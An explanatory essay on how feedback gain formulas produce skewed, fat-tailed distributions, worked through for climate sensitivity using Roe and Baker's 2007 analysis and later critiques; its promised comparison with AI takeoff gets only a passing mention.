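# Feedback amplification and fat tails in climate sensitivity and AI takeoff

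## What are feedback, gain and fat tails?

Feedback occurs when part of a system's output returns to it as input. Roe (2009), in *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red*, credits the abstract idea to Harold Black, an engineer who in 1927 was trying to remove distortion from telephone lines. Climate scientists now use the idea because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat and causes further warming. People who study artificial intelligence use it too, since AI systems can help to design better AI systems.

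Climate sensitivity is the long-run global warming that would follow from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, and decades of argument have not settled its value. Most estimates cluster at a few degrees, with a long tail of small probabilities for much larger values. In *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, Roe and Baker (2007) traced that tail to the arithmetic of feedback. AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level at AI research to far beyond it. After years of argument, views on how fast this would happen still differ widely, and models of the process also contain a critical feedback strength. Can the same algebra explain both the long upper tail of the warming estimates and the wide spread of views on takeoff speed? The algebra is short and applies to any system with the right kind of feedback loop.

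### The gain formula

Take a microphone standing near its own loudspeaker. If a screen keeps the loudspeaker's sound away from the microphone, a singer's note comes out at strength 1. Remove the screen and some of that sound travels back into the microphone, passes through the amplifier again and comes out a second time, at strength f. This second sound returns as well and comes out at strength f × f. The total is

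1 + f + f² + f³ + …

The number f is the feedback factor, the fraction of the system's response that returns as further input. (In a real room the returning sounds arrive late and partly cancel at some pitches. The toy version ignores this.)

If S is the total, multiplying the series by f gives the same series without its first term, so S − fS = 1 and S = 1/(1 − f). This is the gain, the final response divided by the response without feedback. Roe reaches the same formula without a series, by looking for a state in which nothing changes any more. In that state, the total response must equal the response to the original push plus f times the total response. If f is negative, the loop damps the response and the gain is below 1.

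As f increases, the gain rises slowly at first and then very steeply. The last two columns of the table show the gain if the true f is 0.04 below or above the stated value.

| Feedback factor f | Gain | Gain if f is 0.04 lower | Gain if f is 0.04 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.65 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7.1 | 16.7 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 11.1 | 100 |

The error barely changes the gain at f = 0.5, but at f = 0.95 it lowers the gain by about 9 in one direction and raises it by 80 in the other. Roe differentiates the formula to show that, for small errors, the error in the gain is the error in f multiplied by the square of the gain. A gain of 2 therefore magnifies the error fourfold, and a gain of 10 magnifies it a hundredfold.

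When several feedbacks act at once, their factors add but their gains do not. In one of Roe's examples, one feedback alone would give a gain of 1.5 and another alone a gain of 2. Their factors, 1/3 and 1/2, sum to 5/6, which gives a combined gain of 6. This is higher than the 2.5 or so one might expect, because each feedback also amplifies what the other has added. If f is the sum of many separately uncertain pieces, the central limit theorem (sums of many independent errors tend towards a bell curve) gives some reason to draw the uncertainty about f as a bell curve, but no such reason for the gain.

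The statistician Cosma Shalizi tested this numerically in *This Climate Goes to Eleven* (2007), a blog post on Roe and Baker's paper. Shalizi drew 10,000 values of f from a bell curve with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1, and computed the gain for each. The values of f were nearly symmetric, with the lowest quarter spanning 0.28 and the highest quarter 0.29. But the lowest quarter of the gains ran from 1.3 to 2.1, and the highest quarter from 3.0 to almost 26. Halving the standard deviation lowered the largest gain to about 5.

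### Fat and thin tails

A lopsided distribution need not have a fat tail. Fatness depends on how quickly the probability falls far from the center. Nordhaus (2010) notes in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that no definition is generally accepted. Here, a tail is fat if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls only as a power of x. Conte and Kelly (2021) use essentially the same definition in *Understanding the Improbable*, their survey of environmental economics. Tails that fall as fast as a bell curve's, or that end altogether, count as thin.

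The power is called the tail index, written α. *Extreme proxies for causal identification* (2026) sets out the standard form, in which the chance of exceeding x equals x to the power −α, multiplied by a factor that changes too slowly to matter at large x. A smaller index means a fatter tail. Doubling x divides the chance by eight when the index is 3, but only by two when it is 1.

Extreme values are more likely under a power law than under a bell curve, and the ratio between the two probabilities grows rapidly with distance from the mean. Conte and Kelly put the chance of landing more than three standard deviations above the mean at 0.13% for a bell curve and 1.5% for a Pareto distribution (the textbook power law) with index 3. A million draws from the bell curve would probably contain no value more than five standard deviations above the mean, while a million from that Pareto distribution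 would contain about 5,000. The chance of landing more than ten standard deviations above the mean is roughly one in a thousand for the Pareto distribution and about one in 10²³ for the bell curve.

A very fat tail can also make the mean infinite. A power law has a finite mean only if its index exceeds 1, and a finite variance only if it exceeds 2, as Nassim Taleb notes in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). At an index of exactly 1, values between 10 and 100 contribute as much to the mean as values between 100 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 10,000, and so on, so the sum grows without limit. In practice some upper bound always exists, so, as Conte and Kelly point out, an infinite mean or other moment in a fitted curve means that the data contain few or no observations near the bound.

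### From the density of f to the tail of the gain

Whether the gain has a fat tail depends entirely on how much probability lies just below f = 1. For f below 1, the gain exceeds x exactly when f lies between 1 − 1/x and 1, an interval of width 1/x. The gain therefore exceeds 10 when f is between 0.9 and 1, and 100 when f is between 0.99 and 1.

Suppose the probability density of f (the height of its probability curve) has some positive value p at f = 1 and does not jump there. The probability that f lies in a thin strip of width 1/x just below 1 is roughly height times width, or p/x. So the chance that the gain exceeds x falls as 1/x, and the tail index is 1. The index is the same whether the rest of the curve is bell-shaped, flat or three-humped.

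The result belongs to a general fact about reciprocals. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, shows that if some quantity has positive density at zero, the density of its reciprocal falls as 1/x². Here the quantity is 1 − f. *A Heavy-Tailed Algebra for Probabilistic Programming* (2023) proves the same under the bare conditions that the density is continuous at zero and positive there. (A density that falls as 1/x² and a chance of exceeding x that falls as 1/x are the same tail in two descriptions. The power for the density is always one higher, which causes a good deal of confusion.)

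The density might instead shrink to zero as f approaches 1, behaving there like c(1 − f)ᵏ for some constant c and positive power k. The area under the density within the strip is then c/(k + 1) times (1/x)ᵏ⁺¹. The tail index is therefore k + 1, so the tail is thinner when the density falls to zero faster. Vila, Nakano and Castro (2026), in *Tail representations for absolute, signed-power, inverse, and logarithmic moments*, prove the corresponding result for averages, which gives the last two columns below.

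| Density of f close to 1 | Chance that the gain exceeds a large x | Mean of the gain | Variance of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive at 1 | Falls as 1/x | Infinite | Infinite |
| Falls to zero in a straight line (k = 1) | Falls as 1/x² | Finite | Infinite |
| Falls to zero as (1 − f)² (k = 2) | Falls as 1/x³ | Finite | Finite |
| Zero above some maximum f below 1 | Zero beyond a maximum gain | Finite | Finite |

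The density 6f(1 − f) between 0 and 1 belongs in the second row, even though it is a symmetric hump with its peak at f = 0.5. The gain at that peak is 2, but the mean gain is 3 and the gain's variance is infinite. The economist Martin Weitzman assumed k = 1 throughout his climate economics paper *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting* (2009), taking it as a fair translation of the common claim that values of f just under 1 are improbable but not negligible. The gain has infinite variance for any density with k = 1, whether or not it is bell-shaped.

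Conte and Kelly give the distribution in Roe and Baker's paper a tail index of 2 and infer an infinite variance. An index of 2 fits Weitzman's assumption, but Roe and Baker used a bell curve for f, which is still slightly above zero at f = 1. By the definition above, the resulting distribution has an index of 1, and its mean is infinite as well.

The tail index fixes how fast the chance of a large gain falls as the gain grows, but not how large that chance is to begin with, which matters a great deal in practice. With Shalizi's mean of 0.6, the chance of a gain above 10 is about 4.4% if the standard deviation is 0.2, about 0.13% if it is 0.1, and about one in a billion if it is 0.05. All three gain distributions have tail index 1 and, strictly, an infinite mean, but in the third a gain above 10 is too unlikely to worry about.

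The last row of the table covers systems in which f cannot come near 1. If physics or engineering guarantees that f never exceeds 0.9, the gain never exceeds 10, and there is no fat tail. If the maximum f is 0.999, the gain can still reach 1,000, and over most of the range below that the distribution may be hard to distinguish from a true power law. Such a cap rules out an infinite mean, and so defeats any argument that needs one, but it changes almost nothing for someone worried about a gain of 50.

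### What happens when f reaches 1

The gain formula divides by zero at f = 1, its critical value. Above that, it gives negative numbers. For example, f = 1.1 gives a "gain" of −10, which doesn't describe the response of the microphone or any other system. The formula assumes that the response eventually settles, which doesn't happen when f is 1 or more.

In the series, when f = 1, every trip round the loop adds as much as the one before, so the total climbs steadily without limit. When f is above 1, every trip adds more than the last. Early on, the totals show no sharp change at f = 1. After ten terms, the total is 8.0 for f = 0.95, 10 for f = 1 and 12.6 for f = 1.05. After a hundred terms, the totals are 19.9, 100 and about 2,610. The first has nearly reached its steady response of 20, while the other two will keep growing without limit.

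A microphone in this state howls, and the howl grows louder until the amplifier reaches its maximum power. Roe makes the same point about physical systems in general, that runaway growth continues until some process left out of the simple model stops it. An f above 1 therefore means that the linear model no longer describes the system adequately, and the eventual size of the response depends on things that f does not include. Roe also warns against the common but mistaken belief that any positive feedback must run away. Every row of the first table describes a positive feedback with a stable outcome.

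This is a problem if the uncertainty about f is drawn as a bell curve, because the curve extends past 1. Roe and Baker, in the supplement to their paper, treat the gain there as undefined. Weitzman supposes that the curve must stop at 1, because a climate with a larger f would have run away at some time in the past, but concedes that it is far from clear how to make the cut. A clean cut leaves the density positive at 1 and the tail index at 1. Tapering the curve linearly to zero at 1 raises the index to 2 and makes the mean gain finite. The two curves may differ only in a narrow range that contains very little probability, so measurements of f will seldom distinguish them.

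Cutting off the distribution at f = 1 also requires an independent reason to rule out higher values. Without one, the probability that f is at or above 1 has to be counted, and it can exceed the probability of a very large finite gain. If f has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the chance of a gain above 100 is about 0.3%, while the chance that f is at or above 1 is about 2.3%. For AI research, estimates of the feedback strength lie on both sides of 1, so the probability that f is at or above 1 matters more than the far tail of the gain.

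## Why do uncertain feedbacks give climate sensitivity a long upper tail?

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air holds back about 4 watts of heat for every square metre of the Earth's surface. The planet then warms until it radiates that much more heat to space. If only temperature changed, about 1.2°C of warming would restore the balance, because warmer bodies give off more heat. But warming also changes water vapour, ice and clouds, and these changes, called feedbacks, add or remove heat.

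### The physical feedbacks

The strongest of these feedbacks comes from water vapour. Warmer air can hold more of it. *An Assessment of Climate Feedbacks in Coupled Ocean–Atmosphere Models* (Soden and Held, 2006) compared 14 climate models. In all of them, relative humidity stayed nearly constant as the climate warmed, so the amount of vapour rose in proportion to what the air could hold.

A second change cancels part of this effect. In the models, the air several kilometres up warms more than the air at the surface and radiates the extra heat to space. This negative feedback is called the lapse rate feedback, after the rate at which temperature falls with height. Models with more warming aloft also have more water vapour there, so a model with an unusually strong water vapour feedback usually has an unusually strong lapse rate feedback to offset it. Soden and Held therefore consider the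 two together. Across the models, the water vapour feedback ranges from 1.48 to 2.14 watts per square metre per degree of warming and the lapse rate feedback from −1.27 to −0.41, but their sum ranges only from 0.81 to 1.20.

Snow and ice reflect sunlight. When they melt, they expose darker land and water, which absorb more sunlight and cause further warming. This is usually called the ice albedo feedback, albedo being the fraction of sunlight that a surface reflects. The course text *Global Warming Science* points out that the same positive feedback can amplify a cooling, since spreading ice reflects more sunlight.

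Cloud feedbacks are harder to estimate, partly because many of the processes involved are too small for global models to represent directly, and different models approximate them in different ways. Clouds cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and they warm it by absorbing heat from the surface and radiating less to space from their colder tops. Either effect can change in a warmer climate. The IPCC's *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a 2021 chapter from the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, describes how different types of cloud change. High clouds rise, so their tops stay about as cold as before while the surface warms, and they trap more heat. Low clouds over the subtropical oceans shrink and reflect less sunlight. Over the Southern Ocean, many small droplets replace large ice crystals, which makes the clouds more reflective and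 counteracts some of the warming.

Roe and Baker took their estimates from Colman's 2003 compilation of published model results and from the models that Soden and Held compared. The table gives the mean of each feedback factor, with the standard deviation between models in brackets.

| Feedback | Colman | Soden and Held |
|---|---|---|
| Water vapour and lapse rate | 0.42 (0.06) | 0.31 (0.04) |
| Clouds | 0.17 (0.11) | 0.22 (0.12) |
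| Ice albedo | 0.11 (0.06) | 0.09 (0.02) |
| Total f | 0.70 (0.14) | 0.62 (0.13) |

The mean of the total feedback is the sum of the individual means. If the errors are independent, the variances add too, so the feedback with the largest standard deviation accounts for a disproportionate share of the total variance. Clouds contribute less than water vapour to the mean in both columns, but they account for about 63% of the variance in Colman's figures and 88% in Soden and Held's.

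Some of the apparent disagreement between models about cloud feedback may come from Soden and Held's method. They subtracted the other feedbacks from each model's overall response, which leaves the errors in everything else inside the cloud figure. They put the resulting error at about 0.22 in their units, against a standard deviation between models of 0.37. The IPCC still ranked clouds as the largest source of uncertainty in 2021, though with a narrower range than before. The variance of the total also depends on how the feedbacks vary together, as Huybers (2010) notes. In the models that the IPCC chapter examines, adding the spreads as if they were independent gives a total 17% wider than the models actually show. This error is modest, but the formula for climate sensitivity magnifies errors in f.

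The factors add because each measures the extra heat that one feedback supplies per degree of warming, and heat from different sources adds up. Neither the gains nor the warmings can be added in this way. With Soden and Held's means, water vapour and lapse rate alone would add 0.5°C to the 1.2°C, clouds alone 0.3°C and ice alone 0.1°C. Adding these separate effects gives a total of about 2.2°C, but when all the feedbacks act together, f is 0.62 and the warming is 3.2°C.

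### From a bell curve to a skewed one

The 2007 paper starts from the heat balance. Roe and Baker assume that the feedbacks together supply extra heat in proportion to the warming. If T is the eventual warming and T₀ is the 1.2°C without feedback, the gain formula becomes

T = T₀/(1 − f)

This describes only the final state, after the oceans have finished warming. Most estimates at the time peaked between 2 and 4.5°C, which corresponds to f between about 0.4 and 0.73.

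Next they describe the uncertainty about f by a bell curve with mean f̄ and standard deviation σ. The algebra is the same whether the spread represents gaps in understanding of the physics, errors in observations, or real variation in the strength of the feedbacks.

What remains is to convert a curve for f into a curve for T. The probability that f lies in some narrow strip must equal the probability that T lies in the matching strip. Since f = 1 − T₀/T, a strip of width dT in temperature corresponds to a strip of width (T₀/T²)dT in f. Multiplying the bell curve by this factor gives the paper's main result, the probability density of the warming:

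h(T) = (T₀/T²) × 1/(σ√(2π)) × exp[−½((1 − f̄ − T₀/T)/σ)²]

The factor T₀/T² produces the long upper tail. Around 3°C, an interval of f 0.01 wide covers about 0.075°C of warming. Around 9°C, an interval of the same width covers nine times as much, so its probability is spread over a wider range of temperatures.

Roe and Baker illustrate this with f̄ = 0.65 and σ = 0.13, values typical of the climate models. (The mean is close to the IPCC chapter's 2021 central estimate, in which feedbacks multiply the warming by 2.8, so f is about 0.64.) Equal steps in f then produce very unequal steps in temperature.

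| Distance of f from its mean | f | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below | 0.39 | 2.0°C |
| 1 standard deviation below | 0.52 | 2.5°C |
| At the mean | 0.65 | 3.4°C |
| 1 standard deviation above | 0.78 | 5.5°C |
| 2 standard deviations above | 0.91 | 13.3°C |

The median warming is 3.4°C for any σ, because half the bell curve lies on each side of its mean. The peak of the temperature curve is lower, at about 2.8°C. Roughly 26% of the probability lies above 4.5°C and 6% above 8°C, but only about 3% below 2°C.

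About 0.4% of the probability lies at f = 1 or more, values that Roe and Baker call unphysical. That share is small enough to ignore for most purposes in this example, but it grows quickly as σ increases.

### How well the curve fits published estimates

The formula has only two adjustable numbers, f̄ and σ, and Roe and Baker checked it against estimates that other groups had made by much more laborious methods. One came from climateprediction.net, an experiment that ran about 5,700 versions of a climate model with different treatments of clouds and other processes. With just the totals from Colman and from Soden and Held as inputs, the formula came quite close to the experiment's distribution of climate sensitivity. Neither total came from that experiment, so the agreement is evidence that the feedbacks combine in roughly the simple way the formula assumes. Fitting the two numbers to the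 experiment (f̄ = 0.67, σ = 0.12) brought the curves closer still.

They then fitted the formula to six more studies, which had used a variety of methods. For each published curve, they chose f̄ and σ to match the position and height of the peak, then used the formula to calculate the rest. The fits were mostly good, with the main differences in the tails, so the studies agreed on the general shape of the curve. But they disagreed widely about its position. The fitted means run from 0.15, which implies a median warming of 1.4°C, to 0.86, which implies 8.6°C. The fitted standard deviations run from 0.10 to 0.35.

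The most extreme of these fits also shows the limits of the bell curve. It has a mean of 0.86 and a standard deviation of 0.35, which puts about 34% of the probability at f = 1 or above, where the formula has no meaning. The fitted curve came from a 2002 study by Gregory and colleagues, who estimated sensitivity from climate observations. Their equation has the same mathematical form as Roe and Baker's, so the close match is not surprising.

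It does help to explain why estimates from observations are skewed too. Roe and Baker (2008) worked through the present-day figures in a talk, *The shape of things to come*. The world had warmed by 0.65°C. Greenhouse gases and other influences were adding 1.8 watts per square metre, give or take 0.42, and 0.85 of that was still heating the planet, mostly the ocean, instead of returning to space. Sensitivity is proportional to the warming divided by the difference between 1.8 and 0.85. For a doubling of carbon dioxide worth 4 watts, the central figures give 2.7°C. If the added heat is 0.42 higher, the answer drops to 1.9°C, and if it is 0.42 lower, the answer rises to 4.9°C. The result is skewed because the uncertain quantity is again in the denominator, and the calculation doesn't use a climate model.

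Hansen and colleagues had published essentially the same result in 1984, and Schlesinger in 1988, according to a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate the day the paper appeared. The post called the new version probably the most succinct and accessible to date. It also corrected a common belief that the tail exists because clouds in particular are so uncertain. Clouds supply most of the spread in the figures above, but a similar spread from any other feedback would produce the same tail.

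### Would better knowledge of the feedbacks shorten the tail?

Roe and Baker argued that foreseeable progress in climate physics would narrow the distribution of f but would hardly change the chance of warming between 4.5 and 8°C, just above the usual range. They offered this as a likely reason why three decades of research had failed to narrow estimates of climate sensitivity much. Their formula, with the mean of f held at 0.65, gives the following results.

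| σ | 4.5 to 8°C | Above 8°C, with f below 1 | f at 1 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 14% | 13% | 12% |
| 0.20 | 18% | 12% | 4% |
| 0.15 | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| 0.10 | 18% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 0.05 | 5% | Below 0.01% | Practically zero |

(The 2008 slides contain a similar table, but its figures of 20% and 8% for σ = 0.1 match the formula at 0.15.)

The claim about 4.5 to 8°C holds for a wide range of σ. As σ falls from 0.30 to 0.10, the probability of a sensitivity in this interval rises at first and stays between 14% and 20%. Narrowing the bell curve moves some probability out of the interval towards the median, but moves more in from above 8°C. The interval's probability starts to fall only when little probability remains above 8°C.

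The same table is rather encouraging about extreme warming, though. Halving σ from 0.20 to 0.10 cuts the chance of more than 8°C from 12% to 2%, even before counting the cases with f at 1 or above. Roe and Baker themselves say that a smaller σ steadily reduces the probability of very large changes. Their pessimism about the range from 4.5 to 8°C also depends on the starting point. Suppose Soden and Held's figures are right and research halves the spread in the cloud feedback alone, from 0.12 to 0.06, which would be a large scientific achievement. The standard deviation of the total then falls from 0.13 to about 0.075, and the chance of 4.5 to 8°C falls from 15% to 6%.

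### If the feedbacks change with the warming

The derivation treats f as a constant. If f fell as the planet warmed, the loop would weaken when the response was large, and the long upper tail might disappear. Roe and Baker tested this with two well-understood effects. A body's radiation rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so each further degree of warming sheds more heat than the last. The water vapour feedback also weakens as the air grows moister. In their supplement, the two effects together lower f by about 0.003 per degree of warming. In the paper itself, they put the total at 0.01 to 0.02, enough to lower the median in the worked example from 3.4°C to between 3.2 and 3.3°C. They estimate that removing the skew entirely would require f to fall by about 0.15 per degree, roughly fifty times the supplement's figure.

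The test covers only those two effects, and other feedbacks may well have the opposite effect. The 2008 slides cite one modelling study in which sensitivity rose by 40% as the climate warmed and another in which it fell by 20%. According to the paper, several stronger nonlinear interactions might add about 0.1 to σ. The IPCC concluded in 2021, with high confidence, that sensitivity increases with temperature, mainly because the water vapour and cloud feedbacks strengthen, but it could not say by how much. A feedback factor that rises with warming lengthens the distribution's upper tail, so the 2007 test probably has the wrong sign for the climate as a whole, though its conclusion that the skew remains still holds.

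### Skew and the far tail

Roe and Baker call the shape of the distribution inevitable, and in the 2008 slides they also call the "fat tail" inevitable. These are separate claims, because a lopsided distribution need not have a fat tail.

The curve of T against f bends upwards everywhere below f = 1, so any symmetric spread of f below 1 gives a distribution of warming with a longer upper tail. Warming would be symmetrically distributed only if f were skewed towards low values by just the right amount, and nobody has offered a physical reason for that.

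By the general rule, the far tail depends on the density of f close to 1, and a bell curve sets that density by assumption, with little input from measurements. The slides say that the distribution of f "cannot strictly be Gaussian" but that "any reasonable h(f) will do". Their supplement shows that this is true of the skew but not of the tail. It cuts off the bell curve at the value of f that gives 8°C. With σ = 0.13, the sensitivity distribution still peaks at 2.8°C and its median falls only to 3.3°C, so it remains clearly skewed, but it has no tail beyond 8°C.

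A gentler change, replacing the bell curve from the worked example with a beta distribution, has much the same effect. The beta distribution is a smooth hump between 0 and 1 that falls to zero at both ends. The table compares the two distributions, which both have a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13. The figures for the bell curve leave out the 0.4% of its probability at f = 1 or above.

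| Chance of warming above | Bell curve for f | Beta distribution for f |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 26% | 28% |
| 8°C | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| 16°C | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| 32°C | 0.5% | 0.02% |

The warming distributions produced by the bell curve and the beta distribution are hard to tell apart up to 8°C, and no plausible set of climate measurements would separate them. Above 8°C, the bell curve gives the warming a tail index of 1 and an infinite mean, while the beta distribution gives it a tail index of about 4.4, a mean of 4.1°C and a finite variance. Either can be used to calculate the chance of exceeding 5 or 6°C, but they give completely different answers in calculations that average over all possible warmings.

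Even with the bell curve, the power law appears only at very high warming. Under a power law with an index of 1, doubling the threshold halves the chance of exceeding it. But going from 8 to 16°C divides the chance by 4.3, and going from 64 to 128°C still divides it by 2.2. The index of 1 therefore describes warming of a hundred degrees or more, far beyond the small disturbances to the present climate for which the formula holds.

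The thickness of the tail also depends on the prior, meaning the probabilities assumed before considering the evidence. The supplement shows that the formula is equivalent to a Bayesian calculation whose prior makes every value of f equally likely. Some other studies had instead assumed that every value of the warming was equally likely. With the same evidence, that prior removes the factor T₀/T² and makes the tail fatter. In the worked example, the curve would then level off at about 3% of its peak height, and the total probability would be infinite unless the analyst imposed a maximum warming.

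## Has the climate tail survived criticism and newer evidence?

Roe and Baker claimed that the arithmetic of feedback gives climate sensitivity a long upper tail, and that better climate physics would do little to shorten it. Critics attacked both claims. The distribution is still lopsided, though less so. The second claim has held up less well, because the range has narrowed a good deal since 2007 and little evidence now supports the far end of the tail.

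### How to measure the uncertainty

Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable*, accept the gain formula and agree that it magnifies errors when f is close to 1. But they dispute the claim that reducing uncertainty about f hardly reduces uncertainty about the warming, because Roe and Baker measured the two differently. They used the standard deviation for f, but for the warming they relied largely on the chance that it would be between 4.5 and 8°C.

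The chance of falling in a fixed interval is a poor measure of a distribution's width. For any quantity, if the interval is a little above the center of the distribution, the chance is zero with no uncertainty and close to zero with enormous uncertainty, so it has to level off somewhere in between. Standard deviations of f between 0.10 and 0.20 happen to be where it levels off, which is why Hannart and colleagues call the result a mathematical artefact.

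They prefer ordinary measures of spread, such as the width of the middle half of the distribution. For small errors, the spread in warming equals the spread in f multiplied by T₀/(1 − f̄)², which is about 9.8°C when f̄ is 0.65. Halving the spread in f therefore halves the spread in warming. The table applies this to the earlier worked example, leaving out values of f at 1 or above.

| Standard deviation of f | Middle half of the warming | Width | 5th to 95th percentile |
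|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.4 to 5.1°C | 2.7°C | 1.8 to 15.1°C |
| 0.10 | 2.9 to 4.2°C | 1.4°C | 2.3 to 6.5°C |
| 0.05 | 3.1 to 3.8°C | 0.7°C | 2.8 to 4.5°C |

The middle half shrinks almost exactly in proportion, and the wider range shrinks faster than that.

Hannart and colleagues treat the bell curve as a secondary matter. It gives the warming an infinite variance, so nobody can use the standard deviation to measure the spread, and they would find a log-normal, gamma or beta distribution more convenient. But their main result holds for any of these curves.

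Roe and Armour (2011), in *How sensitive is climate sensitivity*, accept that the range narrows by any measure, but argue that the chance of more than 4.5°C is hard to reduce. In the worked example, halving the standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.10 lowers that chance from 34% to 20%, which is a modest reduction for so much scientific progress. Halving it again lowers the chance to 5%, and Hannart and colleagues thought that the climate models had already reached 0.09.

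Roe and Armour also asked what it would take to remove the skew. They measure skew as the distance from the median to the 95th percentile divided by the distance from the 5th percentile to the median, so a symmetric distribution has a ratio of 1. In the worked example, the ratio is 4.0. To reduce it to 2, the standard deviation of f would have to fall from 0.13 to 0.07, or the mean from 0.65 to 0.31. Reducing it to 1 by narrowing f alone would require cutting the standard deviation about ten-thousandfold.

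They add a physical reason for expecting a symmetric distribution of f. The planet's heat budget ties f to three observable quantities:

f = 1 − 0.3 × (added heat − heat still being absorbed)/(warming so far)

Scientists know the warming and the absorbed heat fairly well. Most of the error comes from the added heat, because pollution particles reflect an uncertain amount of sunlight. Roe and Armour treat that error as roughly symmetric, and since f depends linearly on the added heat, f should be roughly symmetric too. This is a better argument for the hump in the middle of f's distribution than the central limit theorem, but it doesn't determine the density near f = 1.

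### Curvature near the critical value

The gain formula assumes that the extra heat the planet sheds is proportional to its warming. Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another look at climate sensitivity*, point out that this assumption fails exactly where the tail comes from. As f approaches 1, the proportional term shrinks towards zero, and small terms that the formula ignores become the largest ones left. They keep the next term, which grows with the square of the warming. For a doubling of carbon dioxide the heat balance becomes

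4 = 3.33 × (1 − f) × T + q × T²

Here f is the feedback factor in the original climate, and q measures how the feedbacks change as the planet warms. A positive q means the feedbacks weaken. At f = 1 the first term is zero, leaving T = √(4/q). With q = 0.06, T is 8.2°C, whereas the old formula gives infinity.

| f in the original climate | Gain formula (q = 0) | Feedbacks weaken (q = 0.06) | Feedbacks strengthen (q = −0.06) |
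|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4°C | 2.2°C | 2.7°C |
| 0.65 | 3.4°C | 3.0°C | 4.4°C |
| 0.7 | 4.0°C | 3.3°C | 6.7°C |
| 0.9 | 12°C | 5.8°C | No steady state |
| 1 | No steady state | 8.2°C | No steady state |

Any positive q puts a maximum on the warming as long as f does not exceed 1, so the power law and the infinite mean both disappear. But if q is only 0.001, the maximum is 63°C, and the chance of 5 or 8°C is almost unchanged. In a 2010 blog post, also titled *another look at climate sensitivity*, the climate scientist James Annan called the argument elegant but wasn't sure how much it mattered, since a small enough curvature still permits a high sensitivity.

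Whether the tail survives then depends on the size of q. Roe and Baker (2011) collected twelve values from eight modelling studies in their published reply, *Comment on “Another look at climate sensitivity” by Zaliapin and Ghil (2010)*. The values range from −0.063 to 0.060, and four are negative, which lengthens the tail. Zaliapin and Ghil had drawn their curves for q = 0.1, 1 and 10. With q = 1, the equation gives 1.5°C at f = 0.65 and 2.0°C at f = 1, which removes almost all of the skew, but none of the collected values is close to 1.

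The reply does overstate its case. Roe and Baker write that q would have to be almost ten times larger than the models suggest to reduce the skew significantly. Later the same year, Roe and Armour found that q = 0.11, less than twice the top of the range, halves their measure of skew from 4.0 to 2.0 and eliminates the tail above about 8°C. Even 0.06 lowers it to 2.8. (They adjusted f in each case so that the curve still passed through today's best estimate.)

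Roe and Baker also weakened their claim about the far tail. They said they had cut off the distribution at f = 0.85 in their 2007 supplement and still matched the published estimates well, and they described behavior at more extreme values as interesting in principle but unimportant for those estimates. They thus have a sound defence of the skew up to 8°C, but they abandon the part of the curve near f = 1, which is the only part with a tail index of 1.

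In *Reply to Roe and Baker's comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity"*, Zaliapin and Ghil (2011) acknowledge that the 2007 paper uses a linear model deliberately, which removes their main concern. They maintain that its conclusions depend on this linearity and on a broad, symmetric distribution of f. They say a narrow distribution would not skew the warming. It would, because the formula curves upwards everywhere, but only slightly. With a standard deviation of 0.05, Roe and Armour's measure is about 1.6.

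Zaliapin and Ghil's alternative is a simple climate model with two stable states, one warm and one frozen, in which a small push has a large effect only near a tipping point. Roe and Baker replied that the model puts today's average temperature at 300 K, about 12 degrees too warm, and that it would be unstable at the real temperature. Zaliapin and Ghil answered that they had wanted to illustrate the effect and could easily tune the numbers. The exchange settled little about tipping points, which depend on physics that neither side's equation includes.

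### Feedbacks that strengthen with warming

If q is negative, the same quadratic makes the tail worse. Bloch-Johnson, Pierrehumbert and Abbot (2015), in *Feedback temperature dependence determines the risk of high warming*, agree with Zaliapin and Ghil that the linear formula fails near f = 1. They conclude that studies using it probably understate the risk.

Warming strengthens the feedbacks, stronger feedbacks cause more warming, and beyond some point the two effects chase each other without settling. In the table's last column this happens at f = 0.71, far short of 1. It can also arrive without much notice. With f = 0.65 and q = −0.06, the planet settles at 4.4°C after one doubling of carbon dioxide, but after two doublings the equation has no solution. (A real planet would stop somewhere, because still higher terms take over. Bloch-Johnson and colleagues describe possible jumps ranging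 from far short of a runaway greenhouse to hundreds of degrees.)

They estimated from five climate models that q lies between about −0.06 and 0.04 (their paper uses the opposite sign). They then recalculated three published estimates of the warming from a quadrupling of carbon dioxide, using different assumptions about q within roughly this range. The chance of more than 8°C of warming varied from 2% to 13% in one study, from 1% to 20% in another and from 11% to 61% in the third. The risk rises even if feedbacks are equally likely to strengthen or weaken, because strengthening adds more warming than weakening removes. At f = 0.7, the table shows 6.7°C with strengthening and 3.3°C with weakening, compared with 4.0°C if the feedback stays constant.

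Few published models come close to a runaway, perhaps because a runaway is unphysical. A strong feedback may be bound to weaken, for example when there are no low clouds left to lose. But modellers may also be discarding the models that do run away. In one experiment with a Japanese climate model, 20% of the versions had not regained stability 70 years after a doubling of carbon dioxide, and the researchers disregarded them. Modellers who see temperatures climb without end usually suspect a bug, and are usually right, so it is hard to tell how many physically reasonable models have also been discarded.

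Later work suggests that feedbacks strengthen as the climate warms. In *Climate sensitivity increases under higher CO2 levels due to feedback temperature dependence*, Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2021) compared runs of 14 models at different levels of carbon dioxide. In 13 of them, a doubling caused more warming when the starting level was higher. Feedbacks strengthened with temperature in ten, and on average this strengthening added at least 1°C to the warming from a quadrupling. At eight times the original level, they estimate that it adds at least 3°C in six models.

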